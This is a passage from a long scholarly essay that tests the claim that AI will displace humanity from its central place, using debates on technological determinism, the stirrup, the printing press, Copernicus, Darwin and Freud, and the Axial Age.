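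In the same collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguishes three meanings of technological determinism. The normative meaning is that standards such as efficiency have crowded out moral and political judgement. The nomological meaning is that technology causes social change in a law-like way. The third meaning is only that inventions have unforeseen consequences. Bimber argues that only the nomological view should be called determinism, and Martin adds that hardly any historian of technology accepts that view. By this standard, much of what people say about AI isn't determinism. Humm's complaint about optimisation systems is normative, and Harari's market crash is an unforeseen consequence.

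### Technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a darker case in *The Technological Society*, published in 1954. His subject was "technique", meaning any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including advertising and administration as well as machinery. Ellul argued that once one method is measurably better, people have no real choice about adopting it, because a manager who prefers another loses. Each technique also creates problems that seem to need more technique, so technique keeps growing without anyone directing it.

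The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that large technical systems need power supplies, trained staff and suitable laws, so a society that depends on them rearranges itself to keep them running. He called one result "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have.

The word "autonomous" is a little misleading, since neither Ellul nor Winner thought machines had intentions. A commenter on a blog review of the 1994 collection, also called *Does Technology Drive History?*, points out that they never imagined machines shaping culture independently of human beings. In Ellul's system, people do all the work but can't control the overall result. Humm's picture of energy grids and markets that no institution understands could have come from Ellul, and it would not need to include AI.

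Ellul's theory is hard to refute. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, which looks like a society refusing a powerful technique, but a follower of Ellul can always reply that the country only replaced it with other techniques.

### The stirrup and the printing press

Two arguments about particular inventions helped to make historians wary of the view that technology drives history. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. traced feudalism to the stirrup, which let a rider clamp a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of a charging horse. White thought that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel grasped this in the early eighth century. Horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so Martel seized church land and granted it to men who agreed to fight on horseback. White saw this exchange of land for service as the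 root of feudal society. His evidence included new types of weapon in Frankish graves and a change in the words writers used for getting on a horse.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in the journal *Past & Present* in 1963, accusing White of building a long chain of deductions on scanty evidence. They argued that the stirrup made a new way of fighting possible but didn't explain why anyone adopted it. Later surveys found stirrups in only a small share of eighth-century warriors' graves, which weakens the case for a military revolution under Martel. Comparison with other peoples did more to undermine White's argument, because the Avars and the English both had stirrups but did not develop the Frankish system. The Avars, a steppe people, brought stirrups to Europe before the Franks had them. The English had them by 1066 but still fought on foot at Hastings.

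This evidence refuted the idea that the stirrup by itself produces feudalism, though White had never quite held that. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". Whether Europe would have had its mounted aristocracy without the stirrup is still open, because historians can't test it. Many medievalists have also come to doubt that "feudalism" was a single system at all, which makes its cause hard to establish. The same problem is worse for claims about what AI does to "the centre of civilisation", because that term is vaguer than "feudalism".

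Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) makes a more careful argument. Scribes added errors each time they copied a text, whereas a printer could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct the next edition. Astronomers in distant cities could therefore compare the same tables, and knowledge could build up instead of decaying. Eisenstein thought printing had transformed the Renaissance, the Reformation and early modern science, but she stressed that it was *an* agent of change, not the only one.

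In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns denied that printing made texts reliable. Early printed books were full of errors and often pirated, so a buyer couldn't be sure of getting what the author had written. Johns gives the example of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, whose observations Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published in 1712 against his wishes. Flamsteed later got hold of most of the copies and burned them. Johns argued that readers came to trust print because guilds, licensers, booksellers and scholars spent generations making it trustworthy.

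Johns's evidence was stronger on how print became reliable than on how much difference the press made. A badly printed book may still have been far better than the hundredth handwritten copy, which was the comparison Eisenstein had always insisted on. In 2011 the economist Jeremiah Dittmar used city growth to measure the effect of the press. He found that European cities with early presses grew faster than others in the sixteenth century, but had not done so before the presses arrived. But the effect depended on the setting. Richard Bulliet showed in the 1994 collection that social barriers kept block printing out of the mainstream in Islamic countries.

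### From shaping people to acting

Every link in these historical chains is a human action. Martel grants land, a printer corrects a proof, and a mill owner hires a manager. Determinists say that tools shape what people do and leave them little real choice, but they still treat people as the actors. Supporters of the rupture claim say that AI itself becomes an actor, which would make some links in the chain nonhuman.

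| View | What technology does | What people do | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | Settles the form of society | Adapt | Lasting differences between societies with the same technology |
| Soft determinism | Pushes hard, alongside other causes | Choose within limits | Institutions that vary without any relation to technology |
| Autonomous technology (Ellul, Winner) | Grows through the demand for efficiency | Keep it going without steering it | Societies that regularly give up the more efficient method |
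| Rupture claim | Takes decisions itself | Stop being the ones who decide | AI systems in general use that people still direct and overrule |

The two views rely on opposite mechanisms. Heilbroner argues that machines change society because they require particular kinds of people to run them, whereas the rupture claim about work is that machines will stop requiring people. His forecast of a society of technicians and bureaucrats is a useful test because AI systems might do both jobs. If computers continue to require large numbers of technicians and bureaucrats, Heilbroner's determinism will have been the better guide.

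Leo Marx objected even to sentences that make machines the actors. In *Technology*, a 1997 essay on the history of the word, he called the concept hazardous because people use it as the subject of active verbs. His example, quoted in The New Atlantis, is the statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. The statement leaves out the economic and political relations among people that caused the upheaval. He adds, in a passage quoted in *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011), that this habit relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel more powerless.

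An active verb is always shorthand when its subject is a cotton picker, because a landowner decided which field the machine worked in. When an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, a person may have decided the goal but not the steps. The active verb is then more accurate for the agent, although the sentence should still mention the person who set the goal. As long as that person can take the task back, they have only delegated it.

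The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't accept that AI differs from earlier technologies in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object that both hopeful and gloomy forecasts treat AI as something like a separate species. They class it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming actors. The comparison is a reasonable starting point, but it can't settle the question, because people can give an AI system a goal and leave it to work out the steps, which they can't do with electricity.

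### Inevitability

People have presented AI as inevitable since the field began. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, Daniel Kelly finds that these founders were committed to "maximalist claims" about how technological change would affect society. Kelly notes that programs hailed in one decade as the first step towards AI became ordinary software in the next, so "real" AI was always just ahead.

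Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine what such forecasts assume. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones only think it likely. Fisher and Severini argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about history and philosophy, on three points in particular:

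- **Intelligence:** whether something non-biological can be intelligent, and whether people could recognise it if it were.
- **Time frame:** whether trends over centuries, or even since the Big Bang, are a sound basis for prediction.
- **Trajectory:** whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

They describe the trajectory by comparing the growth of bottlenecks (B), the problems that hold progress back, with the growth of innovations (I) that overcome them. If B > I, progress stagnates. If B = I, it continues at a steady rate. If B < I, each innovation makes the next one easier and progress keeps accelerating, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence that bottlenecks matter.

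Long-range curve fitting has a poor record, whether it predicts acceleration or levelling off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The physicist Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent of people. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent.

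Kurzweil relies on these assumptions more than most supporters of the rupture claim do. People could lose their central place in work or authority even under steady progress, because displacement depends on how good and cheap the systems become, not on whether progress accelerates. They could also lose it to systems that understand nothing, so the philosopher John Searle's doubts about machine understanding are irrelevant to displacement. A supporter who drops the assumption of runaway growth must also drop the near date, and perhaps the word "rupture", but can still hold that displacement is possible.

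Believing that a technology is inevitable may also help to bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that if advanced general AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. The historian G. Pascal Zachary offers a precedent in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026). In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The warning led to the Manhattan Project, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The example shows how fear starts a race, and also that a self-fulfilling forecast can be technically correct, since the bomb did work.

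Zachary's main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in October 2025 that AI and robotics could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years. Zachary faults him for describing AI as an independent force acting on Americans. But Sanders also proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and much higher taxes on the wealthy, so he evidently thinks people can change the outcome. That makes him at most a soft determinist, though his language is alarming.

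### A single cause with the same effect everywhere

Claims about "humanity" and "civilisation" usually involve two further assumptions from hard determinism, that a single cause drives change and that it works the same way everywhere. History gives little support to either. Martin reports that Peter Perdue, in the 1994 collection, compares farming in China, medieval western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia, and finds that no single factor, whether technology, population or class, explains the changes, and that several factors reinforced one another.

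Research on AI risk often leaves out the other factors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many of the papers cast AI as humanity's rival, a framing the reviewers trace to Alan Turing's imitation game. Few of the papers consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

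Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, argue that this omission suits the companies, because determinism makes the choices of a few rich and powerful people look inevitable. They cite reports that firms have cut staff because of promised efficiency gains, and in some cases rehired the workers later. Such layoffs can't be an effect of what the software does, since it hadn't yet done it. The example is a good one, but it covers only cases in which the promise failed. Where the software does the job, the employer's decision and the software's ability both help cause the layoff.

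Tudge and Schmitt also dispute that technology has one path. They adopt the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea of "technodiversity", that places with different values can develop different technologies. Their examples are DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose makers put efficiency and access ahead of scale, and an art project in which a robotic arm built for assembly lines plays with cats. The art project shows that people can find new purposes for a machine. DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cheaper way to get much the same abilities could spread AI faster and make its effects more alike from place to place.

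If supporters drop all three inherited assumptions, the claim becomes that in some institutions, for a combination of reasons, AI systems may come to make decisions that people can no longer take back, unless somebody prevents it. Harari's version barely changes, since he already says that the outcome depends on what people do. Rees's argument about the categories of human and machine also changes little, because it was never a forecast. Humm's account of an ecocentric civilisation is weakened the most, because a single new order for the whole planet needs a common cause and a common effect. Without them, that order is one possibility among many.

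### Whether institutions set the pace

The most recent challenge to AI determinism comes from people who expect AI to matter a great deal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether someone takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects. Technological determinists, in their sense, take the power seriously but not the bottlenecks, which they expect superintelligence to remove. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down.

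Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They also ask how institutions could make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulation. They report a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

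This is a strong argument against a sudden rupture but a weaker one against displacement, because a slow change can still end in complete displacement. People also have a reason to remove bottlenecks. If human review delays a new drug, a company that wants the drug sooner will look for ways to reduce that review. The reform that Kapoor and colleagues favour could leave people setting the rules for faster testing, or it could remove a point at which people used to decide. The pace of adoption doesn't show which has happened.

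### How far the historians' objections reach

Some of the historians' objections apply unchanged to AI. Even a capable AI system needs somebody to install it, connect it to accounts and give it permission to act. Societies can refuse or delay adoption, as Islamic countries did with block printing. Heilbroner's point that slave labour discouraged machinery also applies, since employers with cheap workers have less reason to buy AI. So the finding that the same technology has different effects in different places should hold for AI, at least while people control its adoption.

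Johns's argument about printing is different because it relies on a premise that may not hold for AI. People had to make print trustworthy, since a press can't check a proof or punish a pirate. An AI system can check another AI system's work. If organisations let AI systems do the checking, the human effort that shaped earlier technologies would shrink, and historians could no longer assume that people decide what a technology becomes. Johns could still be right about books, but they would be a poor precedent for AI.

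Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued in the 1994 collection that people shape a technical system most while it is young, and that it becomes harder to change as money, skills and other systems gather around it. He called this "technological momentum". Hughes would expect a young system to show the wide variety we see today in how organisations use AI, so that variety is little evidence that people will still be able to shape AI later. But a system can have momentum without agency. A national railway network, for example, is extremely hard to redirect but makes no decisions.

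Historians have also had trouble applying their findings to the present. Zachary quotes Winner's complaint that theories of social construction, which explain technology by the choices of social groups, are good for reconstructing past decisions but "seem distinctly impotent" about current ones. Dunlavy (2024), in *A View from the Periphery, Thoughts on AI, and a Glance Backward*, says she drifted away from the history of technology partly because social construction relied on an "impoverished" idea of power. That weakness matters here because showing that people could have chosen differently does not establish that anyone in particular was in a position to do so.

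### Competition without a law of history

The best reply to the historians starts from that last point. It requires only that rivals lose if they hold back, not that inventions follow a fixed sequence or that there is a law of progress. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made competition part of the argument in 1993, and Kulveit and colleagues also rely on it.

Suppose two rival firms each decide whether to have people approve every important decision or let an AI system decide alone. The table shows one firm's profit in each case, and the other firm faces the same choice.

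| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| Firm hands over | 4 | 2 |

A firm earns one more unit of profit by handing its decisions to AI, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore hand over and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept people in charge. Either firm can take its decisions back, but if it does so alone, its profit falls from 2 to 1. The firms therefore have almost no choice, even though the technology itself doesn't force them to hand over.

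There is evidence that rivalry works this way between states. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over about two hundred years, countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated and competition therefore stronger. Governments did so to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. Japan fits the pattern. It did little to improve its firearms during two centuries of peace and near isolation, then bought modern weapons in a hurry after American warships arrived in 1853.

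The same example shows why this isn't a law. If a regulator imposes a penalty of more than 1 on any firm that hands its decisions to AI, keeping people in charge becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. States are harder to regulate than firms because no higher authority governs them, so they would need an agreement and a way to check that the others were keeping it.

The reply also assumes, as the table does, that keeping people in charge costs money. If human approval catches expensive mistakes, firms that keep it will do better, and competition will protect the human role. Milner and Solstad's evidence concerns how fast states adopt technology, and an army can buy every new weapon while its generals stay in command. To argue that competition leads to displacement, a supporter has to show that organisations that keep people in charge of their AI systems lose to those that don't.

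## Copernicus, Darwin and Freud: were people displaced?

Supporters of the claim often argue that science has already pushed people out of a central place three times, and that AI is now doing it a fourth time. This precedent comes from the history of ideas, so at most it concerns how people see themselves. Its strength depends on what people believed about themselves before each discovery and what changed afterwards.

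### Freud's three blows and the fourth place

The series goes back to a short paper by Freud, *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1917), which tried to explain why so many people disliked his theory. He thought the difficulty was emotional, not intellectual. He believed that everyone starts life directing all their love at themselves, a state he called narcissism, and never fully grows out of it. In his view, humanity as a whole had the same self-love, and scientific research had wounded it three times.

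Freud attributed the cosmological blow to Copernicus. People had taken the Earth's central position as a sign that they were lords of the world. Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun in the third century BC, so he dated the blow to when the idea became generally accepted. He attributed the biological blow to Darwin. He considered the psychological blow, from psychoanalysis, the most painful. Psychoanalysis taught that people can't fully tame their sexual drives and that mental processes are in themselves unconscious, so that "the Ego is not master in its own house".

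The list was useful to Freud. If psychoanalysis hurts people's pride, the theory predicts their refusal to believe it. The list also makes Freud the successor of Copernicus and Darwin. But he didn't invent the whole comparison. *Radical Realism* (2024) notes that the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had already called Darwin the "Copernicus of the organic world".

In 1967, the American historian Bruce Mazlish added computers to the series, calling the divide between people and machines a "fourth discontinuity". According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), Mazlish argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each closed a supposed gap in nature: between the Earth and the universe, people and animals, and the conscious and unconscious mind. He thought the gap between people and machines remained but would soon close. Automation was a common worry at the time. American manufacturers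 had used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Mazlish expanded the argument into a 1993 book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, which Kirkus Reviews judged interesting but "finally, unconvincing".

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2014), in *Rebooting Philosophy*, added the information revolution as a fourth after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, with Alan Turing as its champion. He argued that people now share a world of information with engineered artefacts that often do better in it than people do. He meant ordinary artefacts rather than thinking machines, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books he described them as outperforming people "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

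After chatbots spread, several writers gave AI itself the fourth place, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Santaella and Kaufman (2024) proposed that generative AI is inflicting humanity's fourth narcissistic wound. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, published in Noema, Benjamin Bratton likened reactions to AI to the stages of mourning. Cambria and colleagues later described AI as a "fourth decentering".

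Writers disagree about what the fourth blow is, after Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. Mazlish's version requires only that people and machines work on common principles, while Floridi's requires machines that succeed without understanding anything. More recent versions require machines that rival human intelligence. If such different ideas can all count as the fourth blow, the fact that AI fits the series isn't very informative.

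### The centre as the lowest place

The Copernicus case has had the most scrutiny. In *The great Copernican cliché* (2001), the historian of ideas Dennis Danielson argues that Copernicus's theory raised the Earth's status. He thinks later writers confused being at the centre of the universe with being important.

In Aristotle's physics, heavy matter moves towards the centre of the universe because of the place itself, not because a large body there attracts it. The Earth is at the centre because it consists of the heaviest element. "Down" therefore means towards the centre. The centre is the bottom of the universe in the sense that it is the point in a sphere farthest from the surface, where Aristotle placed the heavens.

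Several medieval and Renaissance writers described the centre of the universe as a lowly place. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote in the twelfth century that things grow darker and more inert the nearer they are to the centre, and he warned readers not to think that the spheres and angels existed for their sake. The Persian scholar al-Biruni called the centre the lowest part of the universe, and Thomas Aquinas called the Earth the coarsest of all bodies. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan frozen in ice at its centre. In 1486 Giovanni Pico described the Earth as "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world", in a work later known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*. He evidently thought that people could live in such a place and still have dignity.

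Copernicus and his followers wrote as if moving the Earth away from the centre raised its status. Copernicus told the pope that God had framed the universe "for our sake". Galileo argued in 1610 that the Earth lights up the Moon just as the Moon lights up the Earth, so it belongs in "the dance of the stars" and is not the sump where the universe's filth collects. Johannes Kepler thought that God had made people to observe the heavens, that they needed a moving platform to do it, and that the Earth, with its orbit midway among the planets, was the best one available. He felt sorry for the inhabitants of Jupiter and suggested that God had given them four moons as a consolation.

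Early opponents of Copernicus's theory had complaints other than the displacement of humanity. *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) describes how the theory reopened problems in physics that scholars thought they had solved, such as what could move a body as heavy as the Earth and why objects should fall towards it if it wasn't at the centre. Martin Luther objected in 1539 that Joshua had commanded the Sun to stand still, not the Earth. Scholars at Catholic universities read Copernicus's book and taught parts of it for about sixty years before the Church turned against the theory in 1616, imposing a ban that lasted until 1822.

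### Where the story of a dethronement came from

Danielson thinks the story arose after 1640. In that year John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus, was still answering opponents who said the Earth must be at the centre because it was made of vile matter and the centre was the worst place. By the mid-1650s or soon afterwards, Cyrano de Bergerac had linked the old astronomy to "the insufferable pride of humans". Bernard de Fontenelle's popular dialogue on the plurality of worlds, published in 1686, praised Copernicus for humbling human vanity. By Goethe's time, people commonly said that the Earth had lost a "colossal privilege".

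Danielson suspects that once Copernicus had seated the Sun on a "royal throne" in the middle, readers came to think of the middle as a place of honour and assumed that people always had. He also suspects that the story of Copernicus demoting humanity lasted because those who tell it can congratulate themselves on being humbler than their ancestors. He admits that he can't prove this, or say exactly when the story began. Singham suggests instead that religious opponents may have spread it to turn believers against Copernicus. Fontenelle counts against that idea, because he admired Copernicus and was delighted by the demotion.

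*A Persistent Myth* (Stoffel, 2022) mostly agrees with Danielson but also makes the best criticism of him, which is that both camps overlook how the old astronomy flattered people. The Earth was low, but it was also at rest, which was considered an enviable state. The blessed heavenly bodies were thought to serve the Earth by circling it, and many believers took this as a sign that the universe existed for people. Medieval thinkers also ranked humans above the stars and just below the angels, so people could believe they lived in the worst part of the universe and still think of themselves as its purpose.

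Stoffel also argues that two pictures of the universe existed side by side for a time. Copernicus's theory would seem like a promotion for the Earth to someone who pictured the universe as a ladder with the Earth at the bottom, but like a loss to someone who pictured it as a lamp with power radiating from the middle. Galileo understood both pictures and presented the old one as unfavourably as he could, so his remark about the sump is partly advocacy.

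There are other reasons for caution. Singham quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn's list of the theological problems that Copernicus raised, which includes the loss of humanity's "intermediate but focal position between the devils and the angels". That is a loss of place, though a subtler one than being dethroned. Danielson's sources are nearly all by learned men, whose books reveal little about what farmers or sailors thought. He also has a cause of his own, and calls the Earth "a first-rate planet" in an article about *A universe of Earths* (Danielson and Graney, 2026), a book on the same subject. Anyone can still check the old texts, whether or not they accept his conclusion.

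Freud dated the blow to when the Copernican theory won general recognition. Most of Danielson's evidence comes from before then, so it only partly undermines Freud's version. Once the theory was accepted, educated Europeans did say that astronomy had humbled humanity, but it is hard to find anyone who was hurt. John Donne lamented that all coherence was gone, and Blaise Pascal was frightened by the silence of infinite space, but they were complaining about disorder and emptiness rather than a loss of rank. Fontenelle, who did write about rank, was pleased. The popular claim that Copernicus's contemporaries felt dethroned is therefore very probably wrong. It is a belief about the past that later generations held, often with some satisfaction.

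### Darwin and Freud as comparisons

Darwin is by far the strongest of the three examples, because a contemporary did object to a loss of status. Bishop Samuel Wilberforce, reviewing *On the Origin of Species* in 1860, made mostly scientific objections, but he also attacked the "degrading notion of the brute origin" of a being made in God's image. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, decided by 1869 that it couldn't account for the human mind.

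Other objections were scientific and had nothing to do with pride. The physicist William Thomson calculated that the Earth was too young for evolution as slow as Darwin described, and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that interbreeding would dilute any useful variation. Most British naturalists accepted within about fifteen years that species share ancestors. Biologists generally agreed on natural selection only in the 1930s and 1940s, after combining it with genetics. Public acceptance is still incomplete. In 2024, Gallup found that 37 per cent of American adults thought God had created humans in their present form.

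It is hard to find institutions that treated people as less central because of Darwin. Britain had passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, well before he published his theory. Its 1876 law regulated animal experiments but let them continue, and kinship with animals gave scientists a better reason to use animals as substitutes for people. One exception is New Zealand's 1999 law restricting research on great apes. Eugenics did far more harm to people. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, partly in the name of improving human heredity. Those people lost control over their bodies to other people, the officials and doctors who ran the programmes.

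Freud's blow is the least secure of the three, because his theory never won the acceptance that the other two did. Critics objected to his emphasis on sex and to his evidence, and the philosopher Karl Popper complained that the theory could explain any behaviour. Some of the opposition also came from wounded pride. German students invoked the "nobility of the human soul" when they burned Freud's books in 1933, though his being Jewish was enough reason for the Nazis to burn them. Psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry in the mid-twentieth century but had lost that position by the 1980s. Psychologists now accept that much of the mind's work is unconscious, but largely because of later experiments. Floridi, who calls Freud's view of his own importance "blatantly self-serving", suggests replacing him in the series with cognitive science or neuroscience.

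In 1954 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., experimented with a wider insanity defence that covered any crime that was the product of mental disease. This gave psychiatrists a large say in who was responsible, but the court abandoned the rule in 1972. The law still treats most adults as responsible for their own decisions in contracts, elections and criminal trials.

### Three cases chosen afterwards

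Three examples are a small sample, and Freud chose them after the fact to support a point about himself. Almost any unsettling idea could come next on a list made this way, and other authors have made different choices. *Smart Learning in the 21st Century* (2025) puts a "Turing revolution" after Freud, but also a "Lobachevsky–Goedel revolution", which showed that humanity will never know the final truth about everything. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) lists machine intelligence among the coming humiliations, along with alien life, virtual realities and the relativity of morality.

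These lists, including Freud's, also leave out discoveries that raised people's opinion of themselves. Isaac Newton showed that a human mind could work out the law that governs how the planets move, and Alexander Pope wrote a couplet comparing him to the light of creation. A fair test would set a rule for what counts as a major discovery about humanity's place, apply it to the whole history of science, and count how many discoveries lowered people's self-image and how many raised it.

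Even if all three blows were real, they would be evidence only about humanity's self-image, which writers easily confuse with its power. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, describes each blow as displacing people from "an assumed position of sovereignty". But living at the supposed centre of the universe never gave anyone the power to govern. Humanity's power over the world grew between Copernicus's book in 1543 and Freud's paper in 1917, as the population rose from roughly half a billion to nearly two billion and people gained steam engines, vaccines and electric light.

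The lower self-image may have helped. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that astronomy did extremely well once astronomers assumed that the Earth has no special place in the laws of nature, and proposes a similar attitude to human intelligence. Stoffel adds that those who told the Copernican story offered people a dignity based on what they could work out, in exchange for one based on where they lived. The theologian Antje Jackelén, in Worldcrunch's *AI on the couch*, thinks humanity coped "quite well" with the first three insults, though she regards AI as a fourth.

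### Whether AI is different

That exchange gives supporters their most interesting reply. If people consoled themselves for losing the centre by taking pride in their intellect, then AI threatens that consolation. The online essay *the fourth humiliation* argues that human self-love now rests on intellect, and that people keep inventing new tests of what machines can't do as machines pass the old ones. Its author, a researcher, admits to thinking "Claude writes the code, but the thinking is still mine". But changing the test isn't always denial, because a machine's success sometimes shows that the test was a poor measure of intelligence.

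People can also find a new source of pride, as they have before. Hong finds that they were already doing so in the 1960s, more than half a century before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. According to Hong, computers and cybernetics (the study of control through feedback) led writers of that time to look for the essence of humanity in emotion instead of intelligence. Either people adjusted long ago to machines challenging their pride in intellect, or the machines of the time were too weak to challenge it seriously.

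Another reply is that people meet AI every day, whereas the Earth's motion makes no difference to anyone's working day. A commenter on the essay notes that medieval Christians believed in nine orders of angels cleverer than themselves, but says it is different when the superior minds "are right there on your computer". Freud would probably have agreed. He thought people resisted psychoanalysis more than Schopenhauer's similar philosophy because psychoanalysis "touches every individual personally". Still, daily contact can make a technology ordinary as well as painful, as with pocket calculators, which few people now find humbling.

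The more important difference is that AI can change people's position by doing their work or making their decisions, whereas a discovery changes what they believe about it. The Earth orbited the Sun before Copernicus, and people had descended from animals long before Darwin. The philosopher John Searle made a related objection to Floridi in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the solar system, natural selection and the unconscious exist whatever anyone thinks of them, but information depends on conscious minds, so the information revolution doesn't belong in the series. His theory of information is disputable, but the contrast between discovering a fact and building a machine is sound.

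This reply makes AI a more serious matter than Copernicus's discovery, but it also weakens the precedent. The three discoveries took no work or authority away from people, so they are a poor guide to a technology that might.

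## The Axial Age, farming and industry measured as turning points

If Copernicus, Darwin and Freud are a poor guide to AI, changes in how people worked and who ruled them may be a better one. Researchers have tried to measure three: the "Axial Age" of the first millennium BCE, the adoption of farming, and the industrial revolution. The Axial Age most resembles an ontological rupture, but the evidence that it was a turning point is the weakest of the three.

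The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in the late 1940s that human history turned on an axis between about 800 and 200 BCE. He thought that people in China, India, Iran, Israel and Greece, with almost no contact between the regions, began to reflect on their own existence and to question the myths that justified their rulers. Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and Plato all lived in this period. The sociologists Shmuel Eisenstadt and Robert Bellah later argued that earlier "archaic" states had god-kings whom everybody obeyed, and that the new ways of thinking made rulers answerable to a higher moral law.

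Some writers now expect AI to bring another such age. The Berggruen Institute's *Noema VII* (2026), a magazine issue on "the next Axial Age", proposes that AI could play the part that written language played in the first one, and that this "New AI-xial Age" necessarily "decenters humans in the cosmos". *What Might The Next Axial Age Look Like?*, by the magazine's editor, Gardels, also reports the researcher Otto Scharmer's opposite worry, that AI is producing an "epistemic monoculture" in which computation is the only way of knowing. The decentring in *Noema VII* concerns humanity's self-image, and the Berggruen Institute treats a loss of human autonomy as a separate danger that it wants people to prevent.

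The dates weaken the parallel with writing. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BCE, some 2,400 years before Jaspers's axis begins. Writing may have been necessary for the change, but it can't explain why the change came when it did.

### Testing the Axial Age trait by trait

Supporters of the Axial Age idea mostly argued from examples they chose themselves. In *A systematic assessment of 'Axial Age' proposals using global comparative historical evidence*, Mullins and colleagues (2018) put the idea in a form they could check against Seshat, a databank that records facts about past societies in a standard form so that researchers can compare them.

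Researchers reduced the Axial Age to twelve traits. Four concern morality: a higher authority that punishes wrongdoing, norms that neighbours enforce, encouragement of cooperation, and all-knowing gods who care how people behave. Three concern rank: rulers are not gods, elites are bound by the same moral rules as commoners, and so are rulers. The other five are institutions: a formal legal code, law that applies to everyone, limits on the ruler's decisions, a professional bureaucracy, and a way to remove a ruler who abuses power.

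Mullins and colleagues scored the successive societies of ten regions for each century from the third millennium BCE to the second millennium CE, giving one point for each of 12 traits they found. Five of the regions were Jaspers's own. The best-known accounts leave out the other five: Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan. Including them matters because a researcher who looks only at Greece and China between 800 and 200 BCE can't learn whether the same traits existed elsewhere or earlier.

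Mullins and colleagues found critical traits of the Axial Age hundreds of years before it supposedly began, and in some cases thousands. The Mesopotamian liturgy *Šurpu*, which probably dates from the late second millennium BCE, names moral and legal offences that people should avoid. Of Jaspers's five regions, only Greece lacked fairly strong moralising beliefs before 800 BCE.

The traits also did not appear together. Egypt had a demanding morality for everyone from farmers to pharaohs, yet it kept its god-kings. Italy had limits on its rulers long before Christianity, then became more autocratic while Christianity was spreading. Buddhism was popular in Japan by the sixth century CE, but the Japanese continued to treat their emperor as divine. If the traits had been parts of one change in human thought, a society that acquired some of them should have acquired most of the rest.

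In *Was There Ever an Axial Age?*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues extended the test to 13 regions, including Hawaii, the Mississippi valley and the Andes. They found the greatest concentration of the twelve traits in the two thousand years after the first millennium BCE. They keep the idea of "axiality" but no longer tie it to one age, arguing that societies turn towards fairer rules at different dates, once they pass a certain size. They propose that terror works in a small state with a united elite but provokes coups and rebellions in a large one, so large states that lasted had to win more cooperation. This explanation fits the pattern they describe, but they have yet to test it as thoroughly as Jaspers's.

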